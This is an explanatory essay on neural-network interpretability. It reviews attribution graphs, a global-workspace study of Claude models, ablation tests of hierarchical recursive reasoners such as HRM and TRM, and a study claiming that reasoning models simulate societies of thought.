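Path patching tests one suspected link at a time, while attribution graphs, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025, map many links at once for a single prompt. The method replaces the network's layers of neurons with transcoders and fixes the attention weights at their values for that prompt. The direct effect of one feature on a later one is then the earlier feature's activation multiplied by a fixed weight, and the graph shows the strongest effects as arrows.

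*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses such a graph to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas. The Texas features, together with features that promote the name of a capital, then activated features that promote "Austin". A shortcut also ran from Dallas to Austin without passing through Texas. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". This intervention is better evidence than the graph's arrows because it was made on the network itself, while the arrows describe the transcoders' imitation of the network.

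Each graph includes error nodes, which stand for the parts of a layer's output that the transcoders failed to reproduce, and the graph can't show what produced them. It also takes the attention weights as given, so it can't explain why a head attended to one word and not another. In GPT-2 small, that would leave out where the name movers were to attend, which was the main content of the message to them. The researchers said the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

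### Workspaces, built and found

Some information has to reach many parts. Connecting each of 20 modules directly to all the others takes 380 one-way channels, while having them all write to and read from one shared store takes 40. Goyal and colleagues built a network around such a store in *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace* (2021). At each step, the modules compete through attention to write to a few memory slots, and then every module reads the slots. Training determines what the modules write, but the designers chose the number of slots and which modules read them.

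In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that something similar had arisen in Anthropic's Claude models without anyone designing it. They took the idea from global workspace theory, which holds that the brain's specialised processes work largely in isolation and that information becomes conscious when it enters a workspace they can all access. The researchers take no position on whether the models have experiences.

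The researchers looked for contents that a model is in a position to put into words. For each layer $\ell$, they measured how a small change to the stream $h$ at one token $t$ affects the final layer's stream at that token and every later one, $t'$, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Combining this with the matrix that turns the final stream into logits gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The "spider" direction, on average, makes the model more likely to produce "spider" now or later. Gurnee and colleagues call the method the Jacobian lens. Their J-space is the set of points that can be made by combining a few of these directions, usually no more than 25.

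The researchers then changed these contents. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8", and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers measured how much of the stream lay along the "spider" and "ant" directions and swapped the two amounts. If the amounts were 6 for "spider" and 1 for "ant", for example, they would subtract 5 times the "spider" vector and add 5 times the "ant" vector. After the swap, the model answered "6". On 50 prompts that required an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

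In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the animals started to work earlier than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. If the "ant" vector simply contained some "6", both swaps should have started to work at the same depth.

The researchers tested whether many processes can read the same content by using one swap with several questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to those for China. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. A store that every process reliably reads would have produced far more successes, though some failures may come from the lens, which only has directions for single-token concepts.

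An experiment with passages in different languages shows particularly clearly that a representation can be present without every process using it. The lens showed "Spanish" while the model processed a Spanish passage, whatever the task. After the researchers replaced that representation with "French", the model said that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in its language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model evidently had another representation of the language for the routine task of continuing the text.

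Removing the ten strongest J-space directions at each token across a wide band of layers had a similarly selective effect. Accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell nearly to zero, while accuracy on ordinary multiple-choice questions hardly changed. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. Written reasoning, whether or not it reads like a discussion, can apparently carry intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to pass through the stream.

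These interventions change the stream for all later parts at once, so they show that at least one of them uses the content, but not which one. The researchers narrowed down which parts carry the content by looking at attention heads. They used the weights to pick the 1% of heads in the relevant layers that copied J-space directions between tokens most strongly and faithfully. In one test, they added a concept's direction to the stream and asked the model whether it detected an implanted thought. Silencing the chosen heads reduced how often it named the concept from 54% to 9%. Silencing the same number of random heads from the same layers didn't reduce it.

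Goyal and colleagues' slots are fixed in number and have known readers, but the J-space is a pattern that researchers have to measure in a stream that carries much else. About 25 of its directions, many of them near-synonyms, were active at a time, and they accounted for less than 10% of the variance in the activations. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present in the J-space at any point, counted across layers. Gurnee and colleagues have not found the mechanism that determines what enters the J-space, and they did not show that the rest of the network consists of separate modules.

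### The replies

Anthropic invited outside researchers to respond. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) broadly accept that the paper found something important. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuroscientific version of global workspace theory, see many parallels with the brain. They also point out that their theory predicts dedicated neurons with long connections, and activity that sustains itself through loops. The J-space instead uses the same neurons as the rest of the model, and information passes through the layers in one direction.

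Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long distinguish three claims. The model may have a set of widely usable representations, those representations may form one connected stream, and that stream may have the structure of a global workspace. They think the evidence is strong for the set but inconclusive for the stream. Different representations could each have wide effects through separate mechanisms and still show up together, because the lens selects directions with large effects on the model's output. Comparing them with random directions, as Gurnee and colleagues did in some tests, doesn't fully rule this out. A better comparison would use other directions that also have large effects. They add that "broadcast" in the original theory means sending information to every module, and that it is unclear what the word means in a network that may not have modules.

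Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies how language models work internally, was persuaded that models have some kind of working memory. He reasons that a concept produced by many circuits and used by many others should have one consistent direction, much as programmers agree on a standard interface. If only one circuit produces a concept and only one reads it, they may use a direction of their own that the lens would miss.

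Nanda and two colleagues also tried to reproduce the results in Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Their tests on multilingual prompts succeeded, and swapping concepts weakly shifted the model's reports in the predicted direction. Their tests on planning rhymes and on arithmetic failed, which Nanda thinks may be due to mistakes in the experiments or to a weaker model. On questions with an intermediate step, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate. That would be expected if swapping "France" worked only because its direction resembles that of "Paris", so the most striking result in Claude hasn't yet been convincingly and independently replicated in another model.

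### Where the comparison with office messages fails

An agent in a team can send a colleague a message in ordinary language, which a researcher can read, but information inside a network may have no particular recipient. Nanda gives the example of a model reading "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At the word "Jordan", the model retrieves facts such as "basketball" and "Chicago" before the text indicates which one it will need. Attention can later select "basketball" and move it to the end of the sentence. The information is more like a file that someone may or may not open than a memo to a particular person. The parts can still be coordinated, because training adjusts the weights of all of them and so can shape both how information is written and how it is read.

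The parts of a model also don't communicate in a fixed code. The direction for a concept changes from layer to layer, so Gurnee and colleagues needed a separate matrix for each one. A concept can also have several representations in the same layer. When they split concept vectors into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it, the inside part carried only 6 to 7% of the variance. Yet swapping that part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the outside part. A researcher who looked for the concept with an ordinary probe might find the larger part and wrongly conclude that the model's answer depended on it. The format can also depend on the task. The models track a line's length to place line breaks, but the count appeared in the J-space only when a question required it.

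In a network, unlike in an office, a message and the work it is about can be the same vector. When the name mover heads in GPT-2 small add "Mary" to the residual stream, that vector both contributes to the answer and acts as a signal to the suppressing heads, so ablation removes both effects. To learn what the signal does, a researcher has to use path patching to remove "Mary" from the suppressing heads' input while leaving its direct contribution to the answer.

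## Testing for hierarchy

Each of the four meanings of hierarchy needs its own test. A map of which parts write and which parts read does not by itself justify an organisation chart with the last readers at the top.

### Nesting

To test for nesting, a researcher divides the system into modules and then checks whether each module divides into smaller modules. At both levels, the modules should be more clearly separated than in networks with shuffled connections, the comparison Filan and colleagues used.

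A transformer is hierarchical by design, since its layers contain attention heads and neurons, but its functions may not be divided along the same lines. Bushnaq and colleagues found that a pair of components spread over several heads carries out attention to the previous token, so the heads are not self-contained subunits for that function.

Published hierarchy scores need checking too. *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015) defines hierarchy as modules composed of modules. In one of the paper's experiments, networks still got high hierarchy scores when the researchers selected against modularity. A network with hardly any modules can't consist of modules within modules, so the score must measure something besides nesting.

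### Authority, and why depth is not rank

One part has authority over another if it determines what the other does with its input. Gottwald and Braun (2018) formalise this in *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints*. In their model, each unit starts from a default policy, which gives the probability of each action before the unit processes its input. Some units only supply input to others, while selectors choose which default policy another unit starts from. For example, a customer who writes to a clerk only supplies input, but a supervisor who tells the clerk to treat today's letters as complaints is a selector.

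One possible test for hierarchy is to keep the receiver's other input fixed, change the supposed manager's output, and check whether the receiver switches from one recognisable behaviour to another. The router in a mixture-of-experts model passes only in part, because it selects which experts run but gives them no instructions.

A layer's depth in a network is not evidence that it has authority over earlier layers. Layer 20 receives layer 19's output but sends nothing back while the network processes a token. Later layers can affect earlier ones only through the text, when the model generates a token and then takes it as input for the next. In companies, feedback from above comes through supervision, incentives and performance reviews. Gordon (2022) notes in *The Information Bottleneck Principle in Corporate Hierarchies* that in neural networks it usually comes through backpropagation, the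 procedure that works out how each weight contributed to an error. But backpropagation happens during training, and it corrects the last layer as well as the first.

Experiments that remove or reorder layers are also evidence against a strict chain of command. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Lad, Gurnee and colleagues deleted single layers from language models or swapped neighbouring ones. The models kept 72 to 95% of their original prediction accuracy without retraining. *Transformer Layers as Painters* (Sun, Pickett and colleagues, 2024) compares the middle layers to painters who pass a canvas down a line, each adding some strokes. Skipping some middle layers, reordering them or running them in parallel reduced performance gradually. Removing the first or last layers did much more damage, and changing the order reduced performance more on mathematics and reasoning tasks than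 on others.

If every layer depended on instructions from a particular neighbour, swapping the two should do far more damage than the experiments found. This doesn't rule out authority altogether, since a company might also keep working if two middle managers swapped roles. The stronger argument is that a later layer cannot send instructions to an earlier one during the same pass.

### Aggregation

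An aggregating hierarchy condenses information on its way up but keeps what the final decision depends on. Mengistu and colleagues gave their networks a logic problem that illustrates this. The input is eight digits, each 0 or 1. One solution is to take the AND of each neighbouring pair (1 only if both digits are 1), then the XOR of each pair of results (1 if exactly one is 1), and then the AND of the last two. For the input 00 11 01 11, the ANDs are 0, 1, 0 and 1, the XORs are 1 and 1, and the answer is 1.

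If all 256 inputs are equally likely, the input contains 8 bits of information. The four ANDs retain 3.2 bits, the two XORs 1.9 and the answer 0.6.

A network can also get the right answer without solving these intermediate sub-problems, so the researchers tested whether it had solved them. They counted a sub-problem as solved if some neuron's output was above a threshold exactly when the sub-problem's answer was true, or exactly when it was false. Some networks solved many sub-problems and combined the results. Others mixed all eight inputs in the first layer and failed this test, even when they were about as accurate.

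Losing information is not enough to pass. Gordon applies a standard result, the data processing inequality, to a company in which each level sees only what the level below sent it:

$$I(L_1; L_2) \ge I(L_1; L_3) \ge \dots \ge I(L_1; L_N)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one level's information reveals about another's. The inequality holds for any strict chain, including one in which every manager garbles the message. The information bottleneck principle adds a requirement of relevance. Given incoming information $X$ and something to predict, $Y$, it looks for the summary $\hat{X}$ that minimises

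$$I(X; \hat{X}) - \beta\, I(Y; \hat{X}),$$

where $\beta$ sets how much relevance counts against brevity. A test for aggregation therefore has to measure two things. The higher part should contain less about the details than the lower part, and nearly as much about whatever the decision depends on.

Few companies are strict chains. In one of Gordon's examples, an executive receives the full report along with its summary, and so can recover anything important the summary left out. In another, a junior analyst attends the meeting where a superior presents the results. Gordon compares these shortcuts with skip connections, which carry a layer's output past the layers that follow it.

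Gordon's paper is a conceptual argument without experiments, but an earlier study tested the effect of such shortcuts in image classifiers. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016), Veit, Wilber and Belongie deleted single layers from two kinds of network. Accuracy fell to chance in the network whose layers formed a strict chain, but hardly changed in the one with skip connections. A transformer's residual stream also depends on skip connections, so a late layer may have much of the original report as well as the summary. Its position alone doesn't show that it works from condensed information.

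### Timescale

To test for a hierarchy of timescales, researchers can record how often each part's state changes. They can then freeze the slower part and see whether the faster one keeps operating under the conditions in place before the freeze.

A dense network doesn't meet the test for hierarchy within a single forward pass, because every layer runs once per token. A team of agents can meet it if one agent sets a plan and waits for hours while the others carry it out.

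### Why a hierarchy might arise

Mengistu and colleagues tested whether a penalty on connections could produce hierarchy in simulated evolution, where small networks mutate and the better ones reproduce. They selected networks either for correct answers alone or for both correct answers and fewer connections. The networks evolved with the penalty became more hierarchical and more modular, solved more of the sub-problems, and reached a solution in fewer generations. Without the penalty, hierarchy did not evolve, although the problem itself was hierarchical.

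To find out why, the researchers generated 20,000 random networks for each possible number of connections. Those with few connections tended to score high on hierarchy without any selection. A connection cost therefore pushes evolution towards networks with few connections, among which hierarchy is common.

The networks evolved with a connection cost also adapted faster to a new problem that shared some sub-problems with the old one, even when the researchers selected against modularity. They acknowledge that having fewer connections to adjust might explain some or all of the advantage. It is also unclear how far the result applies to language models, because a dense network has all its connections from the start and ordinary training does not penalise the number of connections.

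Gottwald and Braun start from limits on the units instead of limits on the wiring. They apply Simon's bounded rationality by making each unit pay for the information it processes. The system as a whole maximises

$$\langle U \rangle - \sum_k \frac{1}{\beta_k}\, I(X_{\text{in}}^k; X_k \mid X_{\text{sel}}^k),$$

where $\langle U \rangle$ is the average benefit of its actions, $X_k$ is the output of unit $k$, $X_{\text{in}}^k$ is its input and $X_{\text{sel}}^k$ is the choice its selectors made. A larger $\beta_k$ means that the unit can process information more cheaply. Each unit pays only for what the selector has not already settled.

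Suppose there are eight equally likely tasks and each needs its own response. A single unit has to process 3 bits to respond correctly every time. A selector can instead use 1 bit to send each task to one of two specialists. Each specialist then has four possible tasks left and needs 2 bits to respond correctly. The total is still 3 bits, but no unit processes more than 2. If no unit can process more than 2 bits, the group can still respond correctly every time, but a single unit can't.

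Gottwald and Braun compared the best possible performance of different arrangements over a wide range of goals and limits. Specialists under coordinating units generally did better than the alternatives. Their calculation assumes that every unit makes the best use of its capacity. It shows why a designer might want a hierarchy, but not that gradient descent would find one.

### Managers that set goals

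Designers can also build authority into a system. *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1992), by Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton, describes a system of managers that learned to find a goal in a maze. Reinforcement learning trains a system through rewards, and in this system the managers assigned both the tasks and the rewards. The top manager was responsible for the whole maze, and the managers below it for smaller and smaller regions. A manager could command the one below to move to a neighbouring region or to search the current one.

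Lower managers earned their reward by obeying commands, even mistaken ones. They didn't have to understand the commands at first, because they could learn which actions earned a reward under each one. Higher managers didn't need to know how lower managers carried out a command.

This system passes the test for authority because a trained worker in the same place moves differently when a researcher changes its command. It also has the other kinds of hierarchy, since regions contain smaller regions, higher managers use a coarser map, and one of their commands can cover many steps at lower levels.

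### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a better-known recent system, HRM, in the language of planners and workers, but HRM lacks the commands and separate rewards. It is a 27-million-parameter network from the company Sapient Intelligence, with a slow "high-level" module for abstract planning and a fast "low-level" module for detailed computation. The developers modelled this design on the different timescales of brain regions.

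Each module keeps a state, $z_H$ for the slow one and $z_L$ for the fast one. With $x$ standing for the puzzle, the fast module updates its state several times,

$$z_L \leftarrow f_L(z_L,\; z_H + x),$$

and then the slow module updates its own state once:

$$z_H \leftarrow f_H(z_H,\; z_L).$$

In the released version, the fast state changes twice for each change of the slow state, and this cycle runs twice in each pass. An outer loop repeats the pass up to 16 times, each time starting from the previous pass's final states. The model computes its answer from $z_H$.

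The equations show that the modules operate on different timescales, but not that the slow one has authority over the fast one. Each module receives the other's state, and both learn from errors in the final answer, with no reward to the fast module for following the slow one.

The published scores attracted a lot of attention. HRM scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a far larger model of the time, scored 34.5%. HRM also found the shortest path in 74.5% of a set of hard mazes. The paper reports nearly perfect accuracy on hard Sudoku puzzles, but the model with that result trained on 3.8 million puzzles rather than the 1,000 used in the main experiments.

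Wang, Li and colleagues had reason to credit the architecture. An ordinary transformer of the same size scored less than half as much as HRM on ARC-AGI-1 and solved none of the Sudokus or mazes when trained on 1,000 examples. But the comparison changed at least two things at once, because replacing the transformer with HRM also added the mechanism that lets the model repeat its passes and decide when to stop.

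They also found that training made the two states differ. They measured how many directions a state varies in with the participation ratio,

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along direction $i$. Equal variance along four directions gives 4, and variance along only one gives 1. After training, the ratio was 90 for the slow state and 30 for the fast one. In an untrained copy the two were almost equal, at 41 and 42. The developers saw a parallel with the mouse cortex, where higher areas also have higher ratios.

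The untrained copy is a good control and shows that the difference was learned. But it doesn't show that the slow state is planning, because a state that stores a different finished grid for each puzzle might also vary in many directions. Wang, Li and colleagues stressed that this evidence was correlational and left open whether the hierarchy was necessary.

### Which components mattered

ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, tested HRM on puzzles that are not publicly available. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize called the first score impressive for such a small model.

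Its staff then replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept everything else, including the outer loop. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about 5 percentage points of HRM. The two performed equally well when the outer loop ran only once. HRM did better with more loops, but the gap closed as the number of loops rose further. HRM also used more computation, which may explain part of its advantage.

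The outer loop made a much larger difference. Going from one pass to two raised the score by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it. Most of the benefit came during training. A model trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass, even when both used only one pass at test time.

Despite these results, the inner schedule may still matter, because performance also fell when ARC Prize raised or lowered the number of fast and slow updates. But the developers had chosen the rest of the setup to suit the original numbers of updates.

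### The Tiny Recursive Model

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) drops the two-level account and the comparison with the brain. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) uses one small network to update both of its states, a current answer and a scratchpad. The network updates the scratchpad several times, then uses it to revise the answer.

The table gives results on hard Sudokus after training on 1,000 puzzles. Depth is the number of layers the input passes through in one round of the outer loop.

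| Version | Parameters | Depth | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27 million | 24 | 55.0% |
| TRM | 5 million | 42 | 87.4% |
| TRM with a separate network for each state | 10 million | 42 | 82.4% |
| TRM with fewer updates | 5 million | 12 | 73.7% |
| TRM with HRM's method of calculating gradients | 5 million | 42 | 56.5% |

Giving each state its own network, as in HRM, lowered accuracy by 5 points at the same depth. This shows that TRM didn't need separate modules, but not that they are harmful in general, since the extra parameters may have made it easier to overfit 1,000 puzzles.

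In the last row, TRM was trained with HRM's shortcut, which calculates gradients only through the final update of each state and treats the earlier updates as fixed. Trained this way, TRM did barely better than HRM. Much of the gap between the two models therefore seems to come from how they were trained, which has little to do with managers and workers.

TRM also did better on the grid puzzles. With 7 million parameters, it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that year's competition.

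TRM keeps one form of hierarchy, because its answer changes less often than its scratchpad. *Steering Recurrent Reasoners at Inference Time with Readout Feedback* (2026) still calls this a "two-level hidden-state hierarchy", with one state for global structure and the other for local details. The difference in timescale does not by itself establish that division between global and local.

Miyanishi and Morimura (2026), in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, tested that claim in both models. They disturbed a state at one position in a puzzle and measured how much of the resulting change stayed nearby. If the slow state were the global planner, its changes should spread further than those of the fast state. In all six combinations of model and task, they stayed at least as local. In TRM's mazes, 58% of the change in the slow state stayed within one step along the path,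 compared with 3% for the fast state, which is about the level expected by chance. Effects did spread more widely through repetition, as the slow state carried them from one cycle to the next, so describing it as a global planner isn't entirely wrong.

### Disabling the supposed manager

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) compared HRM with a flat network of the same size that repeatedly updates a single state. The best version of the flat network solved 51.4% of 500 hard Sudokus, slightly more than HRM. Transformers that made only one pass solved almost none.

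It is safer to call this a tie. The researchers saved the flat network at four points in training and reported the best version's score on the same puzzles they had used to compare the four, which favours the flat network. The other three versions solved only 25 to 34%. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (Ren and Liu, 2026) also puts HRM's accuracy on hard Sudokus at 54.5%. However, the flat network kept up with HRM while using only 8 layers per step, compared with HRM's 24.

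Rodrigues and Kang then disabled each state in turn. HRM normally filled in 81.8% of Sudoku cells correctly. Setting either the slow state or the fast state to zero at every step reduced this by 19.3 points, to about 62%, roughly what a transformer achieves in one pass. A researcher who disabled only the slow state might have taken the drop as evidence that it acted as HRM's manager.

Freezing the slow state (the supposed manager) early on reduced accuracy by 9.1 points, but freezing the fast state (the supposed worker) had almost no effect. The slow state kept improving the answer even when the fast state stopped changing after the opening steps.

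The result of another experiment looks more like authority. The researchers replaced the slow state with one from a different puzzle, and the output shifted towards that puzzle, even though the fast module was still receiving the original. Accuracy fell by more than 60 points. Replacing the fast state had little effect. The slow state might be redirecting the fast module, but the model also produces its answer from the slow state, so the swap may instead have inserted part of the other puzzle's answer. The freezing result makes the second explanation more likely.

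In mazes the roles were different. Replacing the fast state with one from another maze reduced the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points, while replacing the slow state had little effect until the last step. Here the fast state seems to hold the route while the model works on it. The roles changed with the task, although labels such as "planner" and "worker" suggest that they are fixed.

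### A general check

The same two steps can test other claims that a system has a manager. The researcher first compares the system with a flat one that has the same number of parameters and the same amount of computation and tuning. Training each version several times shows how much of the difference is luck. This comparison shows whether the hierarchy improves performance, but not whether it exists, because a hierarchy can exist without helping, and a network designed to be flat might develop one in training.

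The researcher then runs three tests on the supposed manager and, for comparison, on the supposed worker. Removing a part shows whether the system needs it, freezing it shows whether it has to keep changing, and replacing its output with output from another task shows whether it redirects the other parts. If the part is a real manager, replacing its output should change the workers' own activity to suit the new goal before the final answer changes. This order rules out the possibility that the researcher has only overwritten the answer.

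For a team of agents with a lead, the flat version is a team of the same size and token budget but with no lead. The swap is easier to interpret in a team with a lead than in HRM, because the researcher can replace the lead's instructions without changing the team's draft answer.

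## Judging claims that one model reasons as a group

A single model that writes out its reasoning has no obvious members except the voices in its text. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed case that those voices matter, in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*. They studied reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of reasoning before answering, and argue that these models simulate an exchange between differing perspectives and reason better because of it. The researchers count Minsky's *Society of Mind* among the precursors of their work.

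Their argument can be read as making three claims, each of which needs different evidence:

- The text has the form of a dialogue.
- That form helps the model reach correct answers.
- The model contains distinct members, and the text records their exchange.

Kim and colleagues define a society of thought as text generation that simulates social exchange, which commits them only to a claim about the text's form. They decline to say whether the text is a discussion within a simulated group or one mind's simulation of such a discussion. But their abstract describes debate among "internal cognitive perspectives" with distinct personalities and expertise, which a reader could easily take as a claim that the model contains separate members.

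### Labelling the reasoning

The researchers collected written reasoning, or traces, on 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and instruction following. They compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with instruction-tuned models built from the same base models. They used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to count four behaviours in each trace: asking a question and answering it, shifting to a different idea or approach, expressing conflicting perspectives, and reconciling them.

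The differences below are in percentage points. For example, the share of traces with multiple question-and-answer sequences was 34.5 points higher for R1 than for DeepSeek-V3, its instruction-tuned counterpart. Agreement is given as an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two raters' counts match perfectly.

| Behaviour | R1 minus V3 | QwQ minus Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct | Judge's agreement with GPT-5.2 | Judge's agreement with a human |
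|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 34.5 | 45.9 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Perspective shift | 21.3 | 37.8 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Conflict of perspectives | No figure in the main text | 29.3 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Reconciliation | 19.1 | 34.4 | 0.80 | 0.66 |

Kim and colleagues compared models on the same problem and controlled for the logarithm of the trace's length. Without the control for length, the comparison would mean little. If two models both use a phrase once per 1,000 words on average, a 500-word trace would contain it at least twice about 9% of the time, and a 5,000-word trace about 96% of the time. The control assumes that this chance rises linearly with the logarithm of length, but in the example it follows an S-shaped curve. If the two models' traces are rarely of similar length, some of the difference could come from that assumption, though it is unlikely to account for gaps as large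 as QwQ's.

The judge also divided each trace into perspectives. *a closer look at the societies of thought paper*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates from the study's charts that reasoning models averaged 2.9 perspectives per trace and the other models averaged 1.4. To test the judge, Kim and colleagues gave it transcripts of 1,196 human debates without the speakers' names. Its estimates of the number of speakers had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the true numbers. It attributed 82% of the words correctly when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four.

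Those debates all had at least two speakers, so they can't show how many perspectives the judge would find in a transcript of one person thinking aloud. The low average for instruction-tuned models suggests the judge can recognise a smooth monologue. A more relevant test would use a transcript of one mathematician who makes mistakes, notices them and starts again.

### A line of chemistry

One of the published traces shows why this matters. The problem is to count the distinct kinds of hydrogen atom in the final product of a chemical synthesis. R1 first mentions that a similar compound, built on a benzene ring, forms a reactive intermediate with sodium iodide. It then writes, "But here, it's cyclohexa-1,3-diene, not benzene."

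The judge assigned the recollection to an "associative expert" and the reply to a "critical verifier", and labelled the reply a conflict of perspectives. This reading treats the exchange as a sceptic interrupting a colleague who was relying on an analogy.

The same words could also come from one reasoner who remembers an example, notices that the present case is different and checks whether the difference matters. The passage goes on to suggest that the compound could form the same kind of intermediate after all, rather than defending a rival position. The judge also labelled the passage as backtracking, which means abandoning one approach for another, so its labels fit both readings. This is possible because the study's definition of conflict includes "correction" as well as disagreement.

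Four passages in this trace, all assigned to the "critical verifier", show how the labels vary. Each row gives a passage's opening words and the counts for the whole passage.

| Opening words | Perspective shifts | Conflicts | Disagreements | Backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "But here, it's cyclohexa-1,3-diene, not benzene" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "But here, the starting material is cyclohexa-1,3-diene, not benzene" | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
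| "But with two equivalents, likely two additions" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "But it's combined with two equivalents of the other diene" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two passages raise nearly the same objection, but one is counted as backtracking, the other as disagreement, and neither as both. In the third, the reasoner works out a consequence of the recipe without clearly contradicting anyone.

One trace can't show how common such cases are. High agreement between judges doesn't settle whether the behaviours are debates or corrections, because two raters using a definition of conflict that includes self-correction will both count it as conflict. Kim and colleagues also found more of these behaviours on harder problems, but one would expect that in either case, since hard problems lead to more mistakes.

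The labels are good evidence that reasoning models write more questions, objections and changes of direction. To show that this is dialogue, researchers would need a stricter definition of conflict, such as opposition to a position that another identifiable voice has defended. They would also need to show that the judge rarely finds such conflict in one person's reasoning.

### Steering the model towards surprise

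To find out whether conversation improves reasoning, Kim and colleagues changed a model's activations. They used DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a smaller model trained on R1's outputs. With a sparse autoencoder, they found a feature in its 15th layer that responds to expressions of surprise such as "Oh!", mostly in conversational text. They then added the feature's direction $d$, multiplied by a strength $s$, to the residual stream $h_t$ at each token the model generated:

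$$h'_t = h_t + s\,d$$

The test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. On 1,024 puzzles, steering at strength 10 raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and steering at strength −10 lowered it to 23.8%. Positive steering also increased all four conversational behaviours, as well as verification and backtracking.

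The gain is large, but persistence also helps in Countdown, because a solver can check each attempt by doing the sum. If every attempt had an independent 27.1% chance of success, three attempts would succeed $1 - 0.729^3$, or 61%, of the time. The published example fits the idea that the gain comes from making more attempts. The unsteered model makes a short attempt using numbers that aren't in the puzzle, while the steered model tries many combinations before it finds the answer. The researchers controlled for length when they measured the conversational behaviours, but they don't describe doing so when they measured the gain in accuracy.

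Negative steering reduced all four behaviours but lowered accuracy by only 3.3 points, so any dialogue the unsteered model produced apparently contributed little to its score.

Kim and colleagues checked whether steering just any feature would help. They tested 300 random conversational features and 300 random non-conversational ones, and the conversational features raised accuracy by 4.2 points more. But only the conversational features had to be active near the start of a sentence, so some of the difference could come from words like "wait" or "so" that open a new attempt, whether or not they suggest a second speaker.

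The researchers also estimated the chosen feature's indirect effect, through verification and three other reasoning strategies, at 0.066 and its direct effect at 0.228. The direct effect is everything that did not pass through those four strategies, so it would include the benefit of a longer search. A fairer test would make the unsteered model keep working until it had written as much as the steered one.

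### Training on dialogue or monologue

Kim and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on Countdown, rewarding only correct answers and the required format. Over 250 steps, accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%, and questions and conflicts became more common. Perspective shifts increased until about step 160 and then declined, while reconciliation hardly increased. These trends suggest that the behaviours are useful in learning the task, but they don't show whether the benefit comes from dialogue or self-correction.

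In a more informative experiment, the researchers fine-tuned small models on worked examples before training them with reinforcement learning on Countdown. A larger model had written the examples, solving the same 600 problems both as a dialogue between two to four personas and as a monologue. All the solutions were correct.

| Model | Step of reinforcement learning | Accuracy after dialogue | Accuracy after monologue |
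|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 40 | 38% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70 | 11% | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 150 | 40% | 18% |

The LessWrong essay calls this comparison compelling but notes that the two Qwen models ended with almost the same accuracy, while the two Llama models did not. It also reports 6% accuracy at step 40 for the Qwen model without any fine-tuning. Most of the early advantage, 22 of 32 points, therefore came from fine-tuning on worked solutions in either form.

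This is the study's best evidence that the form of dialogue helps, because the dialogues and monologues had the same problems and answers. Kim and colleagues conclude that "conversational structure itself" drives the improvement. But in their published example of a dialogue, one persona reaches 20 and points out that the target is 32, and the other begins to recalculate, while the example monologue goes straight to the solution and checks it. A model trained on the dialogues therefore sees failed attempts and recoveries that may be missing from the monologues. To isolate the effect of having several voices, researchers would need monologues of the same length with the same mistakes and corrections.

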